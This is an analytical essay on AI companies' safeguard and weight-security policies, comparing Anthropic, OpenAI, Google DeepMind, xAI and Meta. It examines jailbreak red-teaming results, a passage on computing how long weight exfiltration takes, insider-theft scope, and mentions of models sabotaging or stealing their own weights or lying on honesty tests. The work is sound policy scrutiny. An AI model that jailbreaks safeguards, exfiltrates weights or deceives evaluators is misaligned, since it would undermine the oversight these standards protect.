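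Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its safeguards for rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Each participant tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if another AI model judged that it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

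The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. A second version, covering chemical weapons, was far more practical, but the researchers tested it only against automated attacks in the study. About 86% of these attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate therefore belong to different systems.

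One participant appeared to find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and they didn't count it against the classifier. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker can use a jailbreak whichever part of the system failed. In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic took the more sensible view that jailbreaks caused by faulty infrastructure are real vulnerabilities.

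The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the study looked only for a single universal jailbreak, since one that works on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this with a calculation about tasks that require many steps. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six questions in ten. In a simplified version of the calculation, an attacker who needed detailed answers for all 20 steps of a task, with a 60% chance at each, would have a 0.6²⁰ chance of getting them all, or about one in 27,000. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a failed step, but a real attacker could rephrase the question or look up the answer elsewhere. The researchers present their slightly more elaborate calculation as an illustration, not an estimate.

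### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a system guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons. There were eight questions this time, and 339 people got past the first. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the study, participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attacks. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, while the other two people's methods didn't meet its definition.

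Anthropic later estimated that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It also pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them.

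Anthropic also argued that the jailbreaks had made the model less useful. Its Safeguards Report compares the detail in the successful jailbroken answers with that in an unguarded model's answers. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 70% as high. Anthropic calls the unguarded scores "consistently much higher", although the jailbroken answers scored better on one question. It also concedes that participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so 70% may understate what a determined attacker could get.

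### What Anthropic offered on each criterion

These are the seven criteria and the evidence that Anthropic published for each.

| Criterion | What Anthropic published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The names of organisations it had consulted, and some general assumptions about attackers | The threats themselves |
| Defence in depth | A list of layers, including refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and rewards for reporting jailbreaks | A measurement of how well the layers work together |
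| Red-teaming | The study and the challenge, automated tests of the version it planned to release, and a trial with novices | How long people attacked the release version, and how many jailbreaks they found |
| Rapid remediation | An experiment in retraining the classifiers | How quickly it notices a jailbreak |
| Monitoring | A list of developments to watch for | The levels that would mean too much risk |
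| Trusted users | A description of how it vets them | Evidence that vetting protects as well as the classifiers do |
| Third-party environments | A short list of measures | The documentation that the criterion requires |

Some of the gaps are justified, since it would be reckless to publish a list of the most likely routes to a biological weapon. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic that the list is complete, and the rest of the argument depends on that list.

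The red-teaming evidence has a different weakness, in that the large human tests were of other systems. At launch, Opus 4's classifiers covered only biological weapons, but participants in the public challenge had attacked classifiers for chemical weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless questions, and Anthropic acknowledged that this might make them less robust.

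Anthropic tried to close the gap with automated tests. The release version blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attacks based on 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier human testing, compared with 93.1% for the system that had survived thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the new classifiers block old attacks, but people attacking a new system will look for new ones. People who attacked the pre-release classifiers found several working jailbreaks.

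The narrow coverage is harder to reconcile with the policy, because the weapons threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For those weapons, Opus 4 launched with refusal training and other older protections but without the classifiers, the main new safeguard. Anthropic was considering extending the classifiers to some of these weapons.

Anthropic had better evidence on remediation. It took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier human testing, generated variations on the first half and trained a classifier on them. Attacks from the second half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Both halves came from the same group of testers, so the attacks in the second half probably resembled those in the first. The new classifier took under an hour to build and an hour or two to evaluate, though Anthropic warned that deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected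 to need weeks or months to address attacks that exploit a more basic flaw.

### What "consistently elicit" came to mean

Anthropic's red-teaming criterion depends on the phrase "consistently elicit", which its policy didn't define. In the Safeguards Report, the company interpreted the phrase by assuming that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It was therefore concerned with "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions and leave the model's abilities largely intact.

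Anthropic also described its reading of the standard as a whole as "largely qualitative". It would identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone get and use these weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that other readings were possible, including some that demand more assurance or cover more routes. It defended its own by arguing that nobody can yet quantify the risk, and that criteria about patching and monitoring make sense only if some attacks get through. The point about patching and monitoring is persuasive. The difficulty of quantifying the risk explains why Anthropic didn't set a limit on expected deaths, but the company could have set a threshold for hours of expert effort, which it had just measured.

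A footnote confirms the strict reading of "other available tools." Anthropic measures the added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so competitors' newer models do not count as available tools.

Under this reading, Anthropic could know of a working jailbreak and still find the criterion met, as it did in May 2025. It reported "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" but argued that most of them had badly degraded the answers and that it had fixes for all of them. It didn't say whether it had applied the fixes before the release.

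To test how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers, Anthropic ran a trial with 24 people who had scientific training but no background in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak is as unhelpful as this one.

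Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The invented attacker in the earlier example, who needs 60 answers and collects three a day, would take about 100 days if a jailbreak worked one day in five, and about 200 if one worked one day in ten. Both are well within the year that an attacker has under Anthropic's weapons threshold. The attacker might also ask all 60 questions on the first day a jailbreak worked. Anthropic thought that such short bursts would help much less than sustained advice and "provisionally excluded" them from its main analysis, but admitted that it couldn't be confident about this. The argument therefore relies heavily on degraded answers and on monitoring that catches repeated attempts.

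The jailbreak in the test case works on 7 of 10 questions. That makes it universal under the Safeguards Report's definition, which requires a majority of questions, but not under the January study's scoring, which required all ten. Anthropic could still approve the release if the answers had lost important details or if it could show that it would patch such jailbreaks within days.

### Independent tests and the 2026 classifiers

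The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

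Several hours is much less than the 33 hours that the fastest winner of Anthropic's challenge needed. The comparison is loose, since the institute's headline results don't identify the models and its questions were different, but it suggests that practised specialists can work much faster than a crowd of volunteers. A single specialist who publishes a jailbreak makes it available to every novice, and Anthropic accounted for this by treating publicly known jailbreaks as the main danger. It thought private sales less likely, partly because it pays up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, though a group with a modest budget could match that price.

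*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a later Anthropic paper, gives some evidence of how well the 2025 classifiers worked. It compares a new system with the previous generation, and counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older system. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model on which Anthropic had tried out its ASL-3 classifiers before launching Opus 4, so it may be close to what the company deployed.

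The new system's computing overhead is about 3.5% of the previous generation's, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities. The result is encouraging, but the difference could be due to luck. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

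### Which criteria Anthropic could have failed

Some of Anthropic's experiments could have produced results bad enough to block the release. If the novices with a jailbreak had planned as well as those with an unguarded model, the company could hardly have argued that jailbreaks badly degrade the model's answers. If retraining had barely reduced the success of later attacks, its argument that it could remediate jailbreaks rapidly would have failed. And if testers had needed only an afternoon to find a universal jailbreak that didn't degrade the answers, Anthropic would have struggled to call the obstacles "significant".

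Between those extremes, it is unclear what would have counted as failure. Anthropic published its interpretation of the standard together with the results, and there is no sign that it set a pass mark beforehand. Readers can't tell whether an average of 20 hours to find a jailbreak, instead of 50, would have changed the verdict. The same goes for the forecast that jailbreaks would be available one day in five to ten. If they turned out to be available far more often, Anthropic expected to "notice and consider costly remediations", which doesn't commit it to withdrawing the model.

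Anthropic meets the criterion on defence in depth by building several layers of safeguards, so no test result could have shown that it failed. For the criterion on threat modelling, a reviewer with access to the unredacted report might have found an attack route that Anthropic had missed, but nobody without that access could. The criterion on trusted users requires the company to "demonstrate" that its other controls give equivalent assurance, but it published only a description of those controls.

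The published evidence for the monitoring criterion falls furthest short of the policy's wording. Anthropic had promised to specify in advance the evidence that would show the system was "operating within the accepted risk range". The Safeguards Report lists things to watch, such as public jailbreaks and stolen credentials, and gives the Responsible Scaling Officer 30 days to investigate and correct any meaningful change. It doesn't state the accepted range, though the unredacted version may. On the public evidence, Anthropic had not clearly met this criterion when it released the model.

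## 2023 to 2026: what counts as enough security for model weights

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covered theft of the model's weights, in addition to the seven deployment criteria. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by some of the company's own staff.

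### Why security is harder to test than jailbreak resistance

A red-teamer who tries a jailbreak learns within minutes whether it worked, and the company can run ten thousand such attempts before a release. Security is harder to judge because success means that no theft happened. If a company's defences were so poor that thieves had, hypothetically, a 20% chance of success each year, it would still have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of going three years without a theft. Several years without a theft are therefore weak evidence of good defences. The company may also have missed a theft, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place.

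Companies can hire people to try to break in, but these tests leave out many kinds of attack. In its report on the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic considered six routes to the weights, including infected laptops, tampered software from suppliers, and coercion of employees. Testers can imitate the first two fairly well, but they can't threaten an engineer's family or spend two years working their way into a trusted job.

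Some parts of the problem are measurable. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, which helps because the weights are so large. The time a thief needs is

T = S / B

where S is the size of the weights and B the rate at which the thief can send data out. A model of one terabyte would take a little over two hours to leave at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Nine days gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025, and expected them to become low enough in time that a thief who had already broken into its systems would still find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed.

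A company could run an outcome test by giving a red team a foothold inside its network. Its security would pass if the team could not move a dummy file the size of the weights out of the network before being caught. Anthropic never put a test like this in its policy. Like the other developers, it mostly defined enough security by listing the attackers to stop or the controls to have in place.

### RAND's scale of attackers

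The usual reference point is a scale from a 2024 report on securing AI model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
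| SL4 | The ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

The scale makes policies easier to compare, but a company can't measure its level directly. Somebody has to judge whether its controls would stop a crime syndicate, usually without evidence from an actual attack by one.

### Anthropic's standard in 2023 and 2024

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would tighten security enough that non-state attackers were "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not do so "without significant expense". Non-state attackers included hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but the category excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

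This is a promise about results, but it is hard to check. Anthropic gave no probability for "unlikely" and no sum for "significant expense", and an amount that would ruin a criminal gang may be trivial for an intelligence agency. The definition of non-state attackers didn't mention employees, but in an appendix Anthropic called for controls that need more than one person's agreement and a security red team that would test for insider threats, so it clearly had its own staff in mind.

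Anthropic called these measures "containment", a term that also covers preventing a model from stealing its own weights. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that version 2.0 deals only with security. This made little difference at ASL-3, because Anthropic had thought an ASL-3 model unlikely to get past even simple barriers.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The new wording isn't obviously weaker than the earlier "unlikely", but it allows for some successful attempts, and a single success is enough for the weights to be stolen.

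The bigger change was the addition of a list of the attackers that the security standard covers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the list includes criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that do not single out particular targets. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, although in 2023 Anthropic had at least promised to make theft expensive for those programmes.

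Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to a state's ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists, but less reassuring if the state steals the model for commercial or military reasons and then fails to guard its copy.

To show that it was highly protected, Anthropic had to meet four criteria:

- map the threats to its weights, following established methods
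- align its controls with recognised security frameworks, covering access, software supply, monitoring and staffing
- "develop plans" to audit the security programme and report the findings to management
- document how models on a partner's systems would meet the same criteria

The audit criterion is much weaker than the red-teaming criterion for deployment. It required Anthropic only to plan security tests, whereas the deployment criterion required it to conduct tests that demonstrate a result. Anthropic expected the security plans to include attacks by "industry-renowned" experts, but it didn't require that those attacks fail.

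The staffing figure is the only number among the criteria. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees on security and related work. In May 2025, it reported 5.2%, down from around 8% a year earlier, and considered the commitment fulfilled. The company was growing quickly, so the team may well have grown while its share fell. The share is easy to check, but it can still be a poor measure of protection.

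The rest of the evidence in the ASL-3 report consists mainly of security controls. Anthropic had added more than 100, such as blocking unapproved software on staff computers and requiring extra review of sensitive code. It also listed certifications, outside audits and exercises in which red teams simulated attacks, but did not report how far the attackers got. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its controls had gaps, and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps.

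Failing the security standard would have had more serious consequences than failing the deployment standard. If Anthropic could not protect the weights properly, its policy required it to find an equally safe interim arrangement, such as an isolated network, or delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training of any model at least as capable, so it had a strong reason to care about how the standard was worded.

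### The insider amendment of May 2025

Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access. Any other insider is "basic". The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker in the finance department without such access counts as basic.

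The definitions also overlap, because someone who could request access but hasn't done so counts as basic under one sentence and sophisticated under the next. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude this person, since otherwise the words "can request" would have no purpose.

| Possible thief | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | Unlikely to succeed | In scope | In scope |
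| Staff with no access to systems that process weights | Insider controls apply | In scope | In scope, unless working for a state |
| Staff who have access or can request it | Insider controls apply | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | Out of scope |
| A state that targets Anthropic | Cannot succeed without significant expense | Out of scope | Out of scope |

On its policy page, Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" to a footnote. Whether it was minor depends partly on how many people it removed from the standard. Anthropic wrote that a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model, but gave no figure and didn't define "systems that process model weights".

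The day after the Opus 4 release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic in a short forum post of quietly lowering its security standard at the last minute (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a trusted, restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

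Anthropic's own controls suggest that the standard excludes the people who matter most. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Everyone who follows this procedure is requesting time-limited access, so the standard doesn't cover them. Anthropic no longer promised to stop these people, although it had built one of its best protections against them, so it may have been safer in practice than its policy required. When it announced the ASL-3 measures, it promised further work on sophisticated insiders, but it set no deadline or target.

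#### The argument over risk

Anthropic explained its concern about each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. A few employees capable of theft would not change that risk much. For models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, it worried that the models might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

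The argument about weapons is based on the number of potential thieves, but it should be based on the number of people who might end up with the model. One employee could make the weights permanently available to everyone by posting them online, whereas a company can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in the ASL-3 report that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its worries about weapons. Its better argument is that a public leak is less likely than a jailbreak attempt. Someone will almost certainly look for a jailbreak, but most employees will never try to steal a model, and those who do would more likely sell it to one buyer than publish it.

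Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons, but noted that people may steal a model for its commercial value and that copies could then spread. He objected more strongly to the argument about AI research, because a less careful company or a hostile state that got hold of such a model could use it to speed up its own AI development. He added that ASL-3 security has to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, so Anthropic could be relying on it for models far more useful to a thief than Opus 4.

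Greenblatt's most practical objection concerns outsiders. Criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against organised cybercrime, but Greenblatt doubted that it could be if it wasn't protected against the employees whose accounts the criminals would use. Hackers and malicious employees pose somewhat different threats, since a hacker who takes over an account still has to get past the physical key and the second person. But hacking an employee is much less useful if that employee can't steal the weights alone.

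He also mentioned a loss of accountability. Security-aware employees can judge their company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under version 2.2, an easy way to do so isn't necessarily a breach of the policy, so an engineer who finds one has less to report.

#### The timing

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would change the wording days before the release if its security already met the old version. He suspected that its security fell short, in which case Anthropic might have been violating its own policy before the amendment.

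He also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late assessment might have found a weakness that the company guarded against until the policy changed. No public evidence shows whether either explanation is right.

Anthropic posted the amendment on its policy page with a marked-up comparison and an explanation, so saying it was done "quietly" is a little unfair. Calling it "minor" is harder to defend. The amendment changed a few words in a footnote, but the standard no longer covered the people with the easiest route to the weights, just as it was about to apply for the first time.

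### Since 2026, a plan for Anthropic and a recommendation for everyone

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets these out side by side. Three of its four thresholds include measures against theft of the weights:

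| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of misuse | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
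| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious research projects on security; comprehensive logs of AI development, searched by AI for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and protection from insiders with the highest level of access |

At the lowest threshold, Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself. Its example of a precaution is central control over outside applications and software updates. Its old ASL-2 standard, which it used for models that were not yet dangerous, aimed to stop "most opportunistic attackers." Anthropic also recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A good reviewer might not accept that argument from a company that could stop only opportunistic attackers.

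At the higher thresholds, Anthropic now recommends more security than it promises. In version 2.2, it expected a model that substantially helps state weapons programmes to need ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect against theft by states. It required at least ASL-4 for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress. In the rewritten policy, protection from states is part of a recommendation that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI notes that some of the recommendations in the rewrite used to be unilateral commitments.

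The change is easier to justify for security than for most other safeguards. Nobody knows how to keep out a determined intelligence agency while hundreds of researchers work with the weights every day, and a company that promised to do so would probably fail. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had started the research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Completing research projects on security does not guarantee that a company will be secure.

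The last row covers insiders again, and more broadly than any earlier row. The recommended controls should restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic doesn't recommend anything as specific about insiders for a model that can help make biological weapons but can't automate research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its beta framework of December 2023, OpenAI said it would harden its security by the time a model scored "high" without safeguards, so that attackers couldn't get round the safeguards by stealing the weights. This might mean restricting access to a named list of people or running the model only in closed environments. OpenAI's own security team would assess what was necessary.

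Version 2, from April 2025, replaced this with a longer list of controls for High models, covering threat modelling, layered defences, restricted access, secure software development, monitoring and independent audits. An auditor can check such a list more easily than a general promise to harden security. But OpenAI didn't tie the list to a RAND level, so even with every control in place, readers couldn't tell whether the controls would stop a criminal gang or only a lone amateur. This uncertainty matters most for models that speed up AI research, because security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists for them at the High level.

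Google DeepMind began with five security levels of its own in May 2024. They ranged from ordinary industry practice, through a level at which most staff could no longer access the weights on their own, to protections the company was still researching. The company didn't assign these levels, or its deployment levels, to particular dangers.

Version 2.0, from February 2025, adopted RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 was a modest target for a model that could help with biological weapons, since RAND doesn't expect a company to stop insiders until SL3.

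In April 2026, version 3.1 introduced a stronger Security Level 2+, which, judging by its name, is still below SL3. Google DeepMind's levels remain recommendations, but they are more informative than OpenAI's list because readers can look up the attacker each RAND level refers to.

### A contractor steals a model

The wording of a company's security standard can determine whether a theft of model weights shows that the company fell short of it. In a hypothetical case, a contractor who can request access to a dangerous model's weights gives a false reason, and a busy colleague approves the request. The contractor then copies the weights to a server abroad and sells them to a criminal group, with no state involved.

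One theft is strong evidence against a claim that theft was unlikely, though it can't strictly disprove it. Suppose a company that meets the standard has a 2% chance of such a theft in a year, and a company that doesn't has a 20% chance. An observer who had thought the company equally likely to meet the standard or miss it should, after a theft, be about 91% sure that it fell short.

| Wording | Does the theft show that the standard was not met? |
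|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Probably |
| Anthropic 2.0 and 2.1 | Probably, since insiders not working for a state were in scope |
| Anthropic 2.2 | No, because the contractor could request access |
| Anthropic 3.4, company plan | No, unless the company had let its ASL-3 protections weaken |
| Anthropic 3.4, recommendation at the lowest threshold | Not by itself, though the company's argument about theft would look much weaker |
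| Anthropic 3.4, recommendation for automated research | Yes, or very nearly |
| OpenAI 2023 | Probably, if the clause promised a result and not just an effort |
| OpenAI 2025 | Only if a listed control was missing or badly run |
| Google DeepMind, SL2 | No, because RAND expects protection from insiders only from SL3 |

Anthropic could argue that a contractor isn't an "internal employee" under versions 2.0 and 2.1. This would be a weak defence, because the footnote on exclusions refers to insiders, and a contractor with access to the weights is clearly one.

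The criminal buyers would have the same model whether they had hacked the contractor's account or bribed him, but version 2.2 could treat the two thefts differently. A hack would count against Anthropic because organised cybercrime was in scope, whereas the company could call the bribery case an insider theft and therefore out of scope.

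## 2025 and 2026: numerical limits at xAI and duties under EU and US rules

In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted a numerical test for adequate safeguards. A model was fit for release only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all loosened or dropped the results they required of their own models. xAI kept its limit for about ten months, during which California and the European Union were turning company safety policies into legal duties.

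### From a draft to a limit of one in twenty

xAI wrote its strictest sentence before it had any numbers. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published that February, safeguards are "adequate only if" Grok's benchmark scores fall within stated thresholds. But the thresholds were placeholders. For a test of practical virology skills, xAI wrote "X% (e.g. 15%)", beside scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best AI models of the time. The draft also covered only future models that xAI hadn't started developing.

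It was unclear whether Grok had to meet these thresholds with its safeguards on or off. If they were on, a model could pass easily by refusing every question, the same flaw as in OpenAI's beta framework. Grok 4 would have failed badly with them off, since xAI later reported that it scored about 60% on the text-only virology questions.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, measures something more useful, namely how often the model answers questions that it ought to refuse. xAI wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The policy restricts help with several steps towards a weapon, such as planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, and growing pathogens. A filter looks for these topics and returns a short refusal. xAI's "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment was an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20"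 on the restricted questions.

This is an outcome test, but xAI allowed itself an exception. It said it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a release, and that the benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that helps trusted defenders more than attackers. xAI didn't limit the exception to that example or specify who could invoke it.

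| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Benchmark scores within thresholds, all placeholders | Answers to under 1 in 20 restricted questions | Same as August | xAI finds the risk acceptable |
| Attacks on the safeguards | Red teams will attack them, with no required result | Unclear whether the limit counts jailbreaks | Same as August | Red-teaming is one kind of evidence |
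| Exception if benefits outweigh risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | None stated |

### What a 5% answer rate allows

Suppose that Grok answers exactly 5% of restricted questions, and that each attempt is independent of the others. A user who tries 20 times will get one answer on average. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. Independence is a strong assumption, however, and the danger depends heavily on why the model answers the 5% that it does. The attacker from the earlier examples needs 60 different answers.

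| Why 5% of attempts succeed | Chance of an answer to one question in 20 tries | What it takes to get all 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, with the same odds on every attempt | 64% | About 1,200 attempts |
| The question, because the model always answers 1 in 20 and never the rest | 5% | Impossible, since the attacker gets about 3 |
| The attack, because 1 method in 20 is a universal jailbreak | 64%, with a new method each time | About 80 attempts |

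All three models have the same answer rate, but the last is far more dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique by AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks AI companies' safety practices, similarly argues that an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it every time, so it hardly matters that most other attacks fail. The group wanted xAI to have people attack the model rather than run a fixed set of questions, and to plan for finding and fixing new jailbreaks.

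xAI's policy also doesn't give the number of questions. If there were 100 and Grok answered four, it would pass, though the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

### What xAI reported

xAI never specified whether the limit applied to plain questions or also to jailbreaks. It could measure both. For a separate set of requests for help with crimes, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes one test without jailbreaks and two with them, one placing the jailbreak in the user's message and the other in the system message.

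The answer can decide whether a model passes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, reports how often the filter missed a restricted question:

| Subject | Plain questions | With a prompt injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The rates for plain questions are within the limit, but those for attacks are well above it. These figures cover only the filter, and the model may still refuse a question that gets past it. For biology questions under attack, the overall answer rate would stay below 5% if the model refused more than three-quarters of those that got through. xAI didn't publish that overall rate.

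xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April while the limit still applied, gives no figure for the filter and says it refuses "almost all direct requests". A later edit to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complains that xAI hadn't said whether Grok 4 met the limit either. About a week after xAI published the policy, the critic asked Grok for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, and got them without any jailbreak. Grok later refused the same request. One answer doesn't prove a rate above 5%, but it suggests that xAI's test questions may have been easier to refuse than real ones.

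#### The honesty limit

xAI set a second limit in August 2025, for the danger that people lose control of an AI system. A model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. AI Lab Watch called this "very silly", because a model with hidden goals could behave honestly in a test, and because 50% is a lot of lying. Grok 4.1 only just met it, with a rate of 49% in its reasoning mode.

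This is the limit that got xAI into trouble. Within weeks the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reported for The Information that the release violated the policy, according to the company's own documents. AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation. The dispute seems to have been about whether a coding model needed to meet the honesty limit. The critic replied on LessWrong that the policy makes no exception for particular uses.

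The honesty limit was a poor measure of danger, but it was precise enough for an outsider to compare it with a published score and accuse xAI of a breach. Hardly any other clause in these companies' policies can be checked this way.

### xAI drops the number

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a revision from December 30, kept both limits. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, has neither. xAI now proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and the decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company writes that it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of danger, without setting out what the tiers are.

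This is a holistic judgement, but the new policy is stricter in some respects. It covers development and internal use as well as release, requires a safety margin, and drops the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks. A scrupulous company might hold back a model that it would have released under the old policy, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that a less scrupulous company should have done so.

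xAI has since reported that its Grok 4.6 model did better than every other model tested at refusing dangerous biology requests, in a test by the company LatchBio. Under the old policy, readers could at least have asked how a refusal rate compared with one in twenty. Now they learn that Grok beats its competitors, which could be true of a model that still answers far too much.

### Meta's limit on residual risk

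Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* sets its limit in words rather than numbers. Under the policy, staff document a model's safeguards and the residual risk, and Meta will not release a model it rates high-risk until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Like OpenAI's 2023 rule, this names the risk level a model must reach with safeguards in place, and lets the company decide whether the model has reached it.

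In April 2026, Meta replaced this policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". Google DeepMind also called its policy more rigorous when it dropped its robustness target, so the description is weak evidence that the adequacy test became harder to pass. At the same time, Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model, which gives outsiders some evidence of how the company applies its policy.

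### The EU Code of Practice

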